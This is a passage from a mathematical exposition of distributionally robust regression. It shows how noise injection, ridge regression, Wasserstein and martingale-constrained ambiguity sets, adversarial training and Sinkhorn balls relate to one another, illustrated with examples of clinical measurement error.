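which for the two covariates with contributions of 1 is 1.0, as it should be. When two covariates on one device have contributions that cancel, the penalty is zero, so grouping is safe only if the covariates really do fail together. If the device can also lose one reading and keep the other, the model has no protection against that.

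## Additive noise: the worst case is a ridge penalty

Dropout noise multiplies each covariate, so its errors grow with the reading. Many instruments err by about the same amount whatever they measure, and additive noise describes them better. For linear regression with squared loss, the theorem for additive noise takes little more than expanding a square. Let the noise $\xi$ be independent of the data, with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For one patient,

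$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\beta^{\top}(x+\xi))^2\big]=(y-\beta^{\top}x)^2-2(y-\beta^{\top}x)\,\beta^{\top}\mathbb{E}[\xi]+\beta^{\top}\mathbb{E}[\xi\xi^{\top}]\beta=(y-\beta^{\top}x)^2+\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta.$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. The noise-injected objective is then $L(\beta)+\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta$, where $L(\beta)$ is the average squared error on the unperturbed sample. If every covariate gets independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the added term is $\sigma^2\|\beta\|^2$, the ordinary ridge penalty.

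Suppose systolic pressure is the only covariate and has variance 400 in the training data, and the second hospital's monitor adds an error with standard deviation 10. Training with that noise multiplies the least-squares coefficient by $400/(400+100)=0.8$. Dropout with $\delta=0.2$ on the centred readings has the same effect, because its penalty weight is $0.25\times400=100$. Changing the units of measurement alters the additive penalty but not the dropout penalty, while moving the zero point alters the dropout penalty but not the additive one, provided the model has a noise-free intercept.

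### Which errors the noise covers

The calculation used only the mean and covariance of the noise. Let $\Delta$ be any perturbation of the covariates that averages to zero for each patient, given that patient's covariates and outcome. This requirement is the martingale constraint. Suppose also that the covariance $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^{\top}]$, averaged over patients, is at most $\Sigma$, which means that no weighted sum of the errors has a larger variance than it would under $\Sigma$. Then

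$$L(\beta)+\beta^{\top}\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^{\top}]\beta\ \le\ L(\beta)+\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta,$$

and every independent mean-zero noise with covariance exactly $\Sigma$ attains the bound, whatever $\beta$ is. The noise may be Gaussian, uniform or the result of a coin toss. Training on any of these solves the DRO problem over the whole set. Dropout noise needed its particular two-valued form because the set in that theorem limits the range of the errors. Here the set limits their variance, and the expected squared loss depends on nothing else.

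The set is wide enough that a monitor may be less precise for some patients than for others, and its precision may even depend on the outcome, as long as the errors average to zero for each patient. For linear regression, the set also contains the whole dropout family if $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}m_j$, where $m_j$ is again the average square of covariate $j$. A dropout-trained linear regression is therefore protected against more errors than the dropout theorem covers, including additive errors of that size that change a value's sign.

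As with dropout, limiting each covariate's error separately is not enough when the errors are correlated. A modeller who knows that two readings come from the same device can include the correlation in $\Sigma$. Otherwise, training with independent noise of twice the variance covers any correlation between the two errors, but it shrinks the coefficients more.

### A limit on the total movement

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, reach the ridge penalty from a different ambiguity set. They start from a Wasserstein ball, in which nature (the adversary, in this literature) may move the data points as long as the average cost of movement stays within a budget $\rho$. Moving a patient's covariates by $\Delta$ costs $\Delta^{\top}M\Delta$, where $M$ is a positive definite matrix chosen by the modeller. With $M$ the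 identity the cost is the squared distance, and a larger diagonal entry makes that covariate more expensive to move. Moving the outcome costs infinitely much. To this ball they add the martingale constraint. Their theorem, for squared loss, is

$$\sup_{\substack{\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid X,Y]=0\\ \mathbb{E}[\Delta^{\top}M\Delta]\le\rho}}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\beta^{\top}(X+\Delta))^2\big]=L(\beta)+\rho\,\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta,$$

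which for $M=I$ is ridge regression with penalty $\rho\|\beta\|^2$.

The proof has three steps. First, expand the square as before. The martingale constraint removes the term linear in $\Delta$, leaving $L(\beta)+\mathbb{E}[(\beta^{\top}\Delta)^2]$. Second, bound what is left. Since $\beta^{\top}\Delta=(M^{-1/2}\beta)^{\top}(M^{1/2}\Delta)$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(\beta^{\top}\Delta)^2\le(\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta)\,(\Delta^{\top}M\Delta),$$

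and the expectation of the right-hand side is at most $\rho\,\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta$. Third, find a perturbation that reaches the bound. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when $\Delta$ is a multiple of $M^{-1}\beta$, so take $\Delta=C\,M^{-1}\beta$, where $C$ is a random number with mean zero, independent of the data. This perturbation costs $\mathrm{Var}(C)\,\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta$ on average. To use exactly the budget, $C$ needs variance

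$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=\frac{\rho}{\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta},$$

and the loss then rises by $\mathrm{Var}(C)\,(\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta)^2=\rho\,\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta$, as claimed.

In their proof sketch, Li and colleagues give $C$ variance $\rho$ without dividing by $\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta$. This omission doesn't affect the theorem, but the noise would then use four times the budget if $\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta$ were 4, and only a quarter of it if the value were ¼.

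For example, let $M=I$, $\beta=(0.8,0.6)$ and $\rho=0.04$. Here $\|\beta\|=1$, so $C$ has standard deviation 0.2 and can be $0.2$ or $-0.2$ with equal probability. Each patient's covariates then move by $(0.16,0.12)$ or $(-0.16,-0.12)$. The prediction moves by 0.2 up or down, and the expected squared loss rises by 0.04. The covariate with the larger coefficient gets the larger error, and the two errors always move the prediction in the same direction.

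If the outcome could also move, with its shifts weighted equally to those of the covariates, the penalty would become $\rho(1+\|\beta\|^2)$. The extra $\rho$ does not depend on $\beta$, so the fitted model would not change.

### Noise in every direction

This worst case depends on $\beta$, which the modeller does not know before training. The obvious substitute is isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction. With $M=I$ and the budget spread evenly over $d$ covariates, each covariate gets variance $\rho/d$ and the penalty is

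$$\frac{\rho}{d}\,\|\beta\|^2,$$

only $1/d$ of the worst-case penalty. The prediction responds only to movement along $\beta$, and isotropic noise spends just $1/d$ of its variance there. With 100 covariates, $\|\beta\|=1$ and $\rho=0.04$, the isotropic penalty is 0.0004 instead of 0.04.

Isotropic noise produces the full penalty if every covariate gets variance $\rho$. Its total variance is then $d\rho$, which is $d$ times the budget, so the noisy distribution lies outside the set in the theorem. Training on it still solves the min-max problem, because the two objectives are the same function of $\beta$. It also gives a stronger guarantee than the transport theorem states. Any mean-zero perturbation within the budget has covariance at most $\rho M^{-1}$, so the budgeted set is contained in the covariance set with $\Sigma=\rho M^{-1}$, and the worst-case loss is the same over both. Ridge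 regression with penalty $\rho\|\beta\|^2$ therefore protects against errors of total variance $\rho$ concentrated in any one direction and errors of variance $\rho$ in all directions at once.

There is also a fixed noise distribution inside the budget that leads to the same model. Let $\beta^{*}$ be the ridge solution, not zero, and perturb the data along $M^{-1}\beta^{*}$ with the variance given above. The noise has covariance

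$$\Sigma^{*}=\rho\,\frac{M^{-1}\beta^{*}\beta^{*\top}M^{-1}}{\beta^{*\top}M^{-1}\beta^{*}},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\Sigma^{*}\beta^{*}=\rho\,M^{-1}\beta^{*}.$$

At $\beta^{*}$, the penalty $\beta^{\top}\Sigma^{*}\beta$ therefore has the same gradient as the ridge penalty. Refitting the model against this noise gives $\beta^{*}$ again, so $\beta^{*}$ and the noise form a Nash equilibrium. As in the example of the monitors that read one unit high or low, the noise is worst for the trained model but not for every model. This noise is of little practical use here, since constructing it requires the ridge solution.

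### Populations that are more spread out

The martingale constraint can be stated for populations as well as for individual records. One distribution dominates another in convex order if it gives every convex function at least as large an expected value. Perturbations with conditional mean zero always produce a dominating distribution, because Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[f(X+\Delta)\mid X]\ge f(X)$ for convex $f$. Li and colleagues cite Strassen's 1965 work for the harder converse, that if one distribution dominates another in convex order, some perturbation with conditional mean zero turns the second into the first.

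Dominance in convex order implies that the means are equal and that every weighted sum of the covariates has at least as much variance as before. The adversary can therefore only spread the population out. The set excludes a hospital whose patients have higher blood pressure on average, and one with more precise monitors. It also excludes misrecorded diagnoses, because if diabetes is coded 0 or 1, an error can only raise a 0 or lower a 1, so it cannot average to zero for each patient.

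The budget can also be restated without mentioning individual movements. Because the perturbation averages to zero given $X$, the cross term drops out of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X+\Delta)^{\top}M(X+\Delta)\big]=\mathbb{E}[X^{\top}MX]+\mathbb{E}[\Delta^{\top}M\Delta].$$

The cost is therefore the increase in the weighted second moment, regardless of which mean-zero perturbation produced the new population. The ambiguity set consists of the populations that dominate the training sample in convex order, have the same distribution of outcomes, and have a weighted second moment at most $\rho$ larger than the sample's.

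A single perturbation has to satisfy both constraints. In slides for a 2022 talk, Li and colleagues write the set as an intersection of a condition on the transport distance and a condition on the conditional mean. If the two conditions are read separately, the set is larger and the theorem fails for it. Take two patients with $x=1$ and $x=-1$, both with outcome 0, and let $\beta=1$, so that the loss is 1. Moving each reading outward by 0.2 gives a mean squared displacement of 0.04 and raises the loss to $1.2^2=1.44$. The new population dominates the old one in convex order and is within the transport budget of 0.04. But a mean-zero perturbation that turns readings of $\pm1$ into $\pm1.2$ has to send one reading in twelve to the opposite side, which gives a mean squared displacement of 0.44. Within a budget of 0.04, mean-zero perturbations can raise the loss only to 1.04.

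### Errors that follow the residuals

The value 1.44 is also the most that an adversary with this budget can achieve when nothing forces the perturbations to average to zero. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, show that with squared loss, squared-distance cost and fixed outcomes

$$\sup_{\mathbb{E}\|\Delta\|^2\le\rho}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\beta^{\top}(X+\Delta))^2\big]=\Big(\sqrt{L(\beta)}+\sqrt{\rho}\,\|\beta\|\Big)^2.$$

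Their result also covers other norms. If the cost uses the largest movement in any one covariate, the penalty contains the sum of the absolute coefficients. Minimising the worst-case loss then gives the square-root lasso, an established regression method.

A form derived by Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, makes the adversary's strategy visible. Let $r_i=y_i-\beta^{\top}x_i$ be the residual of patient $i$. The worst-case loss equals

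$$\sup_{t_i\ge0,\ \frac1n\sum_i t_i^2\le\rho}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|\big)^2.$$

Each patient has an allowance $t_i$, which the adversary uses to push the prediction further from the outcome. The adversary's best allocation is proportional to the size of each residual, $t_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,|r_i|/\sqrt{L(\beta)}$. This enlarges all residuals by the same factor and gives the square-root formula.

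The following table compares the expected losses for $L(\beta)=1$, $\|\beta\|=1$ and $\rho=0.04$.

| Perturbation | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Isotropic noise, total variance 0.04, ten covariates | 1.004 |
| Worst perturbation that averages to zero for each patient | 1.04 |
| Worst perturbation of any kind | 1.44 |

Multiplying out the square-root formula shows where the difference between the last two rows comes from:

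$$L(\beta)+2\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{L(\beta)}\,\|\beta\|+\rho\,\|\beta\|^2=1+0.40+0.04.$$

The last term is the ridge penalty, which is second-order, proportional to the square of the typical movement $\sqrt\rho=0.2$. The middle term is first-order, proportional to the movement itself, and comes from the part of the expansion that the martingale constraint removes. The first-order term therefore dominates more as the perturbations get smaller. With movements a tenth as large, so that $\rho=0.0004$, the mean-zero adversary adds 0.0004 to the loss and the unconstrained one adds 0.0404. The unconstrained adversary's increase is then 101 times the mean-zero adversary's, up from 11 times. If the model fits the training data perfectly, the middle term is zero and both adversaries raise the loss by the same amount.

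The first-order term requires errors that are correlated with the residuals. For blood pressure with a positive coefficient, this would mean readings that are too low for patients who fare worse than the model predicts and too high for those who fare better. A monitor that reads high for everyone does not produce this correlation. If the model has an unpenalised intercept, its residuals average to zero on the training sample, and a constant bias $c$ adds only $(\beta^{\top}c)^2$. Ridge regression therefore remains the min-max solution if we add constant biases to the set under the same total budget, because its worst-case loss does not change and enlarging the set cannot lower any other model's worst-case loss.

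The two adversaries lead to different fitted models for the same budget. For one standardised covariate with least-squares coefficient 1, residual variance 1 and $\rho=0.04$, ridge regression gives a coefficient of $1/1.04=0.96$, and the square-root formula gives 0.80. Against the unconstrained adversary, the best coefficient is exactly zero whenever the correlation between the covariate and the outcome is at most $\sqrt\rho=0.2$, whereas ridge regression shrinks the coefficient by 4% whatever its size.

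When the cost is squared Euclidean distance, however, both problems draw their solutions from the same family. Setting the gradient of the square-root objective to zero gives the equation for ridge regression with penalty weight

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\rho}\,\frac{\sqrt{L(\hat\beta)}}{\|\hat\beta\|},$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the fitted coefficient vector, assumed not to be zero, and the fit is not perfect. In the example, this weight is 0.26. A modeller who tunes the penalty by cross-validation will therefore find the same model under either formulation. That model has two guarantees, one against mean-zero errors with budget $\lambda$ and one against arbitrary errors with budget $\lambda^2\|\hat\beta\|^2/L(\hat\beta)$. For ridge regression with weight 0.04 in the example, the second budget is only about 0.0015, which corresponds to a typical movement of 0.04 instead of 0.2.

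The formula for $\lambda$ also shows that the square-root version penalises more when the residuals are larger, so its budget can be set without knowing how noisy the outcomes are. Statisticians call this the pivotal property. Stefansson and colleagues prove that it holds for Wasserstein balls of every order from 2 upwards. Below order 2 the worst-case squared loss is infinite, because as a point moves farther, its loss grows faster than the budget it uses.

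### Other convex losses

For squared loss the second derivative in the prediction is 2 everywhere. Suppose instead that the second derivative of the loss always lies between $\mu$ and $K$. For this case Li and colleagues bound the worst case over mean-zero perturbations from both sides,

$$L(\beta)+\frac{\mu\rho}{2}\,\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta\ \le\ \sup\ \mathbb{E}[\ell]\ \le\ L(\beta)+\frac{K\rho}{2}\,\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta,$$

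where $L(\beta)$ is now the average of the loss in question. The proof is the earlier one with inequalities. The loss lies between two parabolas that touch it at the unperturbed prediction, and the martingale constraint removes their common linear term. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives the upper bound, and the noise along $M^{-1}\beta$ gives the lower one.

In logistic regression the second derivative at predicted risk $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds ¼, so the worst-case log-likelihood loss is at most

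$$L(\beta)+\frac{\rho}{8}\,\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta.$$

The second derivative approaches zero for confident predictions, so $\mu=0$ and the lower bound is the unperturbed loss. The upper bound certifies a given model, but minimising it does not generally solve the min-max problem.

How tight the bound is depends on the patients. The budget is an average over the whole sample, and under logistic loss, unlike squared loss, the result depends on the shape of the noise and how the adversary distributes it over patients. For the patient in the earlier example, whose predicted risk was 1.8%, small errors raise the expected loss by about 0.009 per unit of $\rho\|\beta\|^2$, compared with 0.125 in the bound. Rare large errors raise it more. A small chance of a misreading that moves the weighted sum from $-4$ to $4$, offset by a slight opposite shift the rest of the time, adds about 0.06 per unit.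 Patients with a predicted risk near 50% are the best targets, since small errors there add the full 0.125 per unit. If the sample contains such a patient and the budget is small, the adversary gets close to the bound by perturbing that patient alone.

Without the martingale constraint, the penalty is again first-order. For logistic loss with fixed outcomes, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy limit the average distance moved, rather than the average squared distance, to $\kappa$ and obtain a worst-case loss of exactly $L(\beta)+\kappa\|\beta\|$. With $\|\beta\|=1$ and $\kappa=0.2$, this adds 0.2 to the loss, whereas the mean-zero adversary with $\rho=0.04$ adds at most 0.005.

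### Allowing a small bias

Few real instruments have errors that average to exactly zero for every patient. Li and colleagues therefore let each patient's average perturbation have length up to $\varepsilon$, where the length of a vector $v$ is $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^{\top}Mv}$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the mean-zero adversary, and removing the limit gives the unconstrained one.

For squared loss and $M=I$, one can find the worst case by splitting each perturbation into a fixed shift and mean-zero noise. The shift for patient $i$ has length $h_i$ and points in the direction that enlarges the residual. The noise uses up the rest of the budget, $\rho-\frac1n\sum_ih_i^2$. The expected loss is

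$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+h_i\|\beta\|\big)^2+\Big(\rho-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nh_i^2\Big)\|\beta\|^2=L(\beta)+\rho\|\beta\|^2+\frac{2\|\beta\|}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|\,h_i.$$

The terms in $h_i^2$ cancel, so a shift raises the loss by the same second-order amount as the noise it replaces, plus a first-order amount. The adversary maximises the last sum subject to $0\le h_i\le\varepsilon$ and $\frac1n\sum_ih_i^2\le\rho$. The paper gives the ridge term as $\rho\|\beta\|^2/2$, which omits the second derivative of the loss. For squared error that derivative is 2, which cancels the factor ½.

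If $\varepsilon^2\le\rho$, every patient gets the full shift $\varepsilon$, and the first-order term is $2\varepsilon\|\beta\|$ times the mean absolute residual. The worst-case losses below use the same values as before and normally distributed residuals, whose mean absolute value is 0.8.

| Largest average shift per patient, $\varepsilon$ | Worst-case squared loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 0.02 | 1.07 |
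| 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 1.36 |
| No limit | 1.44 |

A shift of 0.02 is a tenth of the typical perturbation, yet it raises the damage from 0.04 to 0.07. The ridge guarantee is therefore fragile against even small biases that follow the residuals.

For larger $\varepsilon$, the patients with the largest residuals are shifted by the maximum allowed, and the others are shifted in proportion to their residuals. The limit has no effect once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\sqrt\rho$ times the ratio of the largest residual to the root mean square residual. Li and colleagues give the condition $\varepsilon^2\ge n\rho$, which is sufficient for any data but usually far stricter than necessary. With 2,000 patients it requires $\varepsilon\ge45\sqrt\rho$, whereas $4\sqrt\rho$ is enough if the largest residual is four times the root mean square.

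Other losses and nonlinear models have no such explicit solution, but Li and colleagues prove that the relaxed worst case always equals a dual minimisation problem,

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\ \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n}\ \lambda\rho+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\alpha_i\|_{M^{-1}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{\Delta_i}\Big[\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i,\beta)-\alpha_i^{\top}\Delta_i-\lambda\|\Delta_i\|_M^2\Big].$$

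This requires only a mild continuity condition on the loss and the model, not convexity. The number $\lambda$ is the multiplier on movement, and the vector $\alpha_i$ is the multiplier on the average displacement of patient $i$. The infinite-dimensional search over distributions becomes a search over these multipliers, with a separate worst perturbation $\Delta_i$ for each patient.

Both earlier formulas follow from the dual. With $\varepsilon=0$ the vectors $\alpha_i$ cost nothing, and for squared loss $\alpha_i=-2r_i\beta$ cancels the linear part of the loss. What remains inside the bracket is $r_i^2+(\beta^{\top}\Delta_i)^2-\lambda\|\Delta_i\|_M^2$, which has a finite supremum only if $\lambda\ge\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta$. The smallest such $\lambda$ gives $L(\beta)+\rho\,\beta^{\top}M^{-1}\beta$, the ridge objective. With no limit on $\varepsilon$, every $\alpha_i$ must be zero and nothing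 cancels the linear part. For $M=I$ the supremum is then $r_i^2\,\lambda/(\lambda-\|\beta\|^2)$, and minimising

$$\lambda\rho+L(\beta)\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-\|\beta\|^2}$$

over $\lambda>\|\beta\|^2$ gives the square-root formula.

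## Random noise compared with an adversary who chooses the perturbation

The worst case for the unconstrained adversary in the last section had a closed formula because the model was linear and the loss was simple. In general, finding the worst case requires a separate maximisation for each patient, whereas noise injection requires only an average. A family of ambiguity sets called Sinkhorn balls has noise injection at one end and the unconstrained adversary at the other.

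### The adversary for a general loss

Fix the model, and let $\ell_i(z)$ be the loss on patient $i$ when the covariates $x_i$ are recorded as $z$ and the outcome stays the same. Nature may move the covariates as long as the cost $c(x_i,z)$, averaged over patients, is at most $\rho$. By a duality theorem that Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove under mild conditions, the worst-case loss equals

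$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\ell_i(z)-\lambda\,c(x_i,z)\big]\Big\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of movement. For a given $\lambda$, the adversary moves each patient's covariates to the point that maximises the loss minus the penalty for moving, independently of the other patients. Minimising over $\lambda$ finds the value at which the adversary just uses up the budget.

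For $n$ data points, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that puts all its mass on at most $n+1$ points. Kuhn and colleagues trace how successive authors lowered this number from $n+3$. The extra point is needed because the adversary may have to split the mass of one data point between two locations. For example, suppose there is a single data point at 0, and the loss is 1 if the recorded value reaches a decision boundary at 1 and 0 otherwise. If the mean squared distance moved can be at most 0.5, the adversary can move half of the mass to the boundary, for an expected loss of 0.5. If it had to keep the mass together, it could move it only 0.71, and the loss would be 0.

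Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that a worst-case distribution need not exist. Suppose the cost is distance, the budget is $\kappa$, the data point is again 0 and the loss is $\max(0,z-1)$. Moving a fraction $1/k$ of the mass to $k\kappa$ uses exactly the budget and gives an expected loss of $\kappa-1/k$ for large enough $k$. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to $\kappa$ by moving less mass farther away, but can never reach it.

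### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training example with a perturbed copy that raises the loss, usually one within a fixed distance of the original. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes this as a special case of Wasserstein DRO that limits the largest movement instead of the average. A limit on the average gives the adversary more freedom, because it can move some patients less and others further. In the last section's linear regression example, moving every patient by at most 0.2 can raise the squared loss from 1 to 1.36, while a root mean square movement of 0.2 can raise it to 1.44.

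In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha and colleagues (2017) start from the dual. They fix the penalty $\lambda$ in advance, so they no longer control the exact budget, and alternate between moving training points to increase $\ell_i(z)-\lambda c(x_i,z)$ and updating the model on the moved points. When $c$ is squared distance, this maximization has a single peak if $\lambda$ exceeds half the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient in the covariates. In linear regression the condition is $\lambda>\|\beta\|^2$, which is already necessary for the worst case to be finite.

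For neural networks the condition is much harder to meet. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) note in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that even a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute, and that known upper bounds for standard architectures such as AlexNet reach the order of a million. If the penalty for moving training points is high enough to guarantee a single peak, the points hardly move and the method reduces to ordinary training. Practitioners therefore choose a lower penalty, and gradient ascent then stops at a local peak. The resulting training loss can be well below the true worst case, so it no longer provides a robustness guarantee.

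Local search can also waste the budget by moving points farther than necessary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example with two data points, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, a loss surface with two peaks and $\lambda=3$. Gradient ascent moves the first point to about $(2.2,2.0)$ and the second to about $(-4.0,-2.0)$, for a total squared distance of 36.7. Swapping the destinations would produce the same population with a total of only 28.0. They prove that the adversary falls short of the optimum by at least $\lambda$ times the average excess squared distance per point, or about 13 here. One of their remedies alternates gradient ascent with reassigning the destinations. The other computes the movements as the gradient of a convex neural network, which guarantees that no reassignment could shorten the total.

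### Which worst cases are implausible

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021) object in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the Wasserstein worst-case distribution is discrete even when real measurements vary continuously, and they question whether the method hedges against the right family of distributions. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) raises the same objection about noise in control systems.

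The discreteness of the worst-case distribution is by itself a weak objection, because the guarantee covers every distribution in the ball, including continuous ones. If the loss is continuous, spreading each worst-case point over a tiny neighbourhood also barely changes the expected loss or the distribution's distance from the centre of the ball. Dropout noise is an equally unrealistic description of a blood pressure monitor's errors, and this does not weaken its guarantee for the milder errors in its family.

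The more serious problem is that the Wasserstein adversary chooses each patient's measurement error using the residual, which is not available to a monitor. A bound that allows for such errors can be much higher than any loss that will occur at the second hospital. Li and colleagues' martingale constraint prevents the adversary from targeting the average error. Sinkhorn DRO allows this targeting but penalizes every departure from random noise.

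### The Sinkhorn ball as distorted noise

In Sinkhorn DRO, nature gives patient $i$ a whole distribution $\gamma_i$ of recorded covariates instead of a single destination. Let $g_i$ be the density of $\gamma_i$ with respect to a base measure $\nu$, which for continuous covariates is usually Lebesgue measure, meaning ordinary length, area or volume. The constraint is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\gamma_i}\big[c(x_i,z)+\eta\log g_i(z)\big]\le\rho.$$

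The first term is the transport cost, as before, and the second is an entropy term with weight $\eta>0$. The entropy term is large for concentrated distributions and infinite for a point mass, so nature has to spread the mass out.

The two terms combine into one. Let $Q_i$ be the distribution whose density is proportional to $e^{-c(x_i,z)/\eta}$, and write $Z_i=\int e^{-c(x_i,z)/\eta}\,d\nu(z)$ for the constant that normalises it. Then $c(x_i,z)=-\eta\log q_i(z)-\eta\log Z_i$, where $q_i$ is the density of $Q_i$. Substituting this into the constraint gives

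$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_i\,\|\,Q_i)\le\frac{\bar\rho}{\eta},\qquad \bar\rho=\rho+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log Z_i,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the cost is half the squared distance and $\nu$ is Lebesgue measure, $Q_i$ is a Gaussian centred at $x_i$ with variance $\eta$ in every direction. (With the full squared distance the variance is $\eta/2$.) A Sinkhorn ball is therefore a noise model with some slack. Each patient's covariates receive random noise $Q_i$, and nature may distort the noise as long as the average divergence stays within an allowance.

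The original radius $\rho$ is hard to interpret. For example, with one covariate and $\eta=0.25$, its smallest feasible value is $-0.056$. The adjusted radius $\bar\rho$ is easier to use because the set is empty when $\bar\rho<0$ and grows as $\bar\rho$ increases from zero.

### The dual and the worst-case density

Wang and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss over the Sinkhorn ball equals

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda\bar\rho+\frac{\lambda\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_i}\Big[e^{\ell_i(z)/(\lambda\eta)}\Big]\Big\}.$$

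Under the noise, the supremum in the Wasserstein dual becomes a log-mean-exponential with temperature $T=\lambda\eta$. All noise draws count about equally when $T$ is high, and the draws with the highest losses come to dominate as it falls.

To see where the formula comes from, fix a price $\lambda$ and let $G_i$ be the noise $Q_i$ reweighted in proportion to $e^{\ell_i(z)/T}$. For any distribution $\gamma_i$, writing out the logarithms gives

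$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma_i}[\ell_i]-T\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_i\|Q_i)=T\log\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[e^{\ell_i/T}\big]-T\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_i\|G_i).$$

The left side is the loss that nature causes minus the charge for distorting the noise. The last term on the right is never positive and vanishes only when $\gamma_i=G_i$, so $G_i$ is nature's best choice. At the optimal price, if it is positive, the worst-case density for patient $i$ is

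$$g_i^{*}(z)=\frac{e^{\ell_i(z)/T}\,q_i(z)}{\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[e^{\ell_i/T}]}\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i(z)-\lambda c(x_i,z)}{\lambda\eta}\Big),$$

and the worst-case population is the average of these densities over the patients. Since $g_i^*$ is positive wherever the noise density is, Gaussian noise gives a continuous worst case. Its modes are the peaks of $\ell_i(z)-\lambda c(x_i,z)$, which are the points that the Wasserstein adversary at the same price searches for.

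Consider a single data point at 0 with loss $2z$, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, and temperature 1. Under plain noise the loss averages 0. Reweighting the noise by $e^{2z}$ leaves its variance at 0.25 and moves its mean to $0.25\times2=0.5$, so the expected loss becomes 1. The divergence between the tilted and the original noise is $0.5^2/(2\times0.25)=0.5$. Subtracting this from the loss leaves 0.5, and the log-mean-exponential gives the same value directly:

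$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{2z}\big]=\tfrac12\times4\times0.25=0.5.$$

Here $\eta=0.25$, so the multiplier is $\lambda=4$, and the adjusted radius that gives this multiplier is $\bar\rho=0.25\times0.5=0.125$. With the same radius and half-squared cost, a Wasserstein adversary would move the data point to exactly 0.5, which also gives a loss of 1. For a linear loss, the Sinkhorn worst case is therefore the Wasserstein worst case with random noise added.

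The set in this example also contains untargeted errors, including mean-zero Gaussian noise if its standard deviation is between about 0.20 and 0.89. Exact readings are not in the set, because a point mass has infinite divergence from the noise. But if the loss is convex in the covariates, the expected loss under exact readings is no higher than under mean-zero noise, by Jensen's inequality, so the bound covers them too.

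The base measure $\nu$ determines which values the noise can produce. For a diagnosis coded 0 or 1, $\nu$ can put equal mass on those two values only. With half-squared cost and $\eta=0.25$, the noise then flips a diagnosis with probability $e^{-2}/(1+e^{-2})$, about 12%. Nature can raise or lower this rate for individual patients. The ambiguity sets for dropout and for mean-zero additive noise both exclude this kind of error.

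### From plain noise to the Wasserstein adversary

At the smallest feasible radius, $\bar\rho=0$, every divergence must be zero. Each $\gamma_i$ then equals $Q_i$, and the ball contains only one distribution, the training sample smoothed by noise. The min-max problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_i}\big[\ell(z,y_i,\theta)\big],$$

which is noise injection. In the dual, the optimal price and the temperature go to infinity, and for high temperatures

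$$T\log\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[e^{\ell_i/T}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell_i]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{Q_i}(\ell_i)}{2T}.$$

So a slight enlargement of the ball adds a penalty on how much a patient's loss varies from one noise draw to the next.

This limit alone implies little about robustness, because any training procedure is optimal over the single distribution it trains on. The theorems for dropout and for additive noise in linear regression are much stronger, because in those settings the noise-injected loss is the worst-case loss over a large set.

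At the other extreme, $\eta$ goes to zero with $\lambda$ fixed. The noise variance and the temperature both vanish, and the largest value of $\ell_i(z)-\lambda c(x_i,z)$ dominates the exponential average. The log-mean-exponential then converges to the supremum, which gives the Wasserstein dual. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust State Estimation via System Level Synthesis* (2026) finds the same two extremes in engineering, where the method interpolates between a standard design for average squared error and the Wasserstein design. Raising $\eta$ spreads the noise out. Wang and Xie (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets*, observe that as $\eta$ grows without limit, the worst-case distribution becomes uniform with respect to the base measure and no longer depends on the recorded values.

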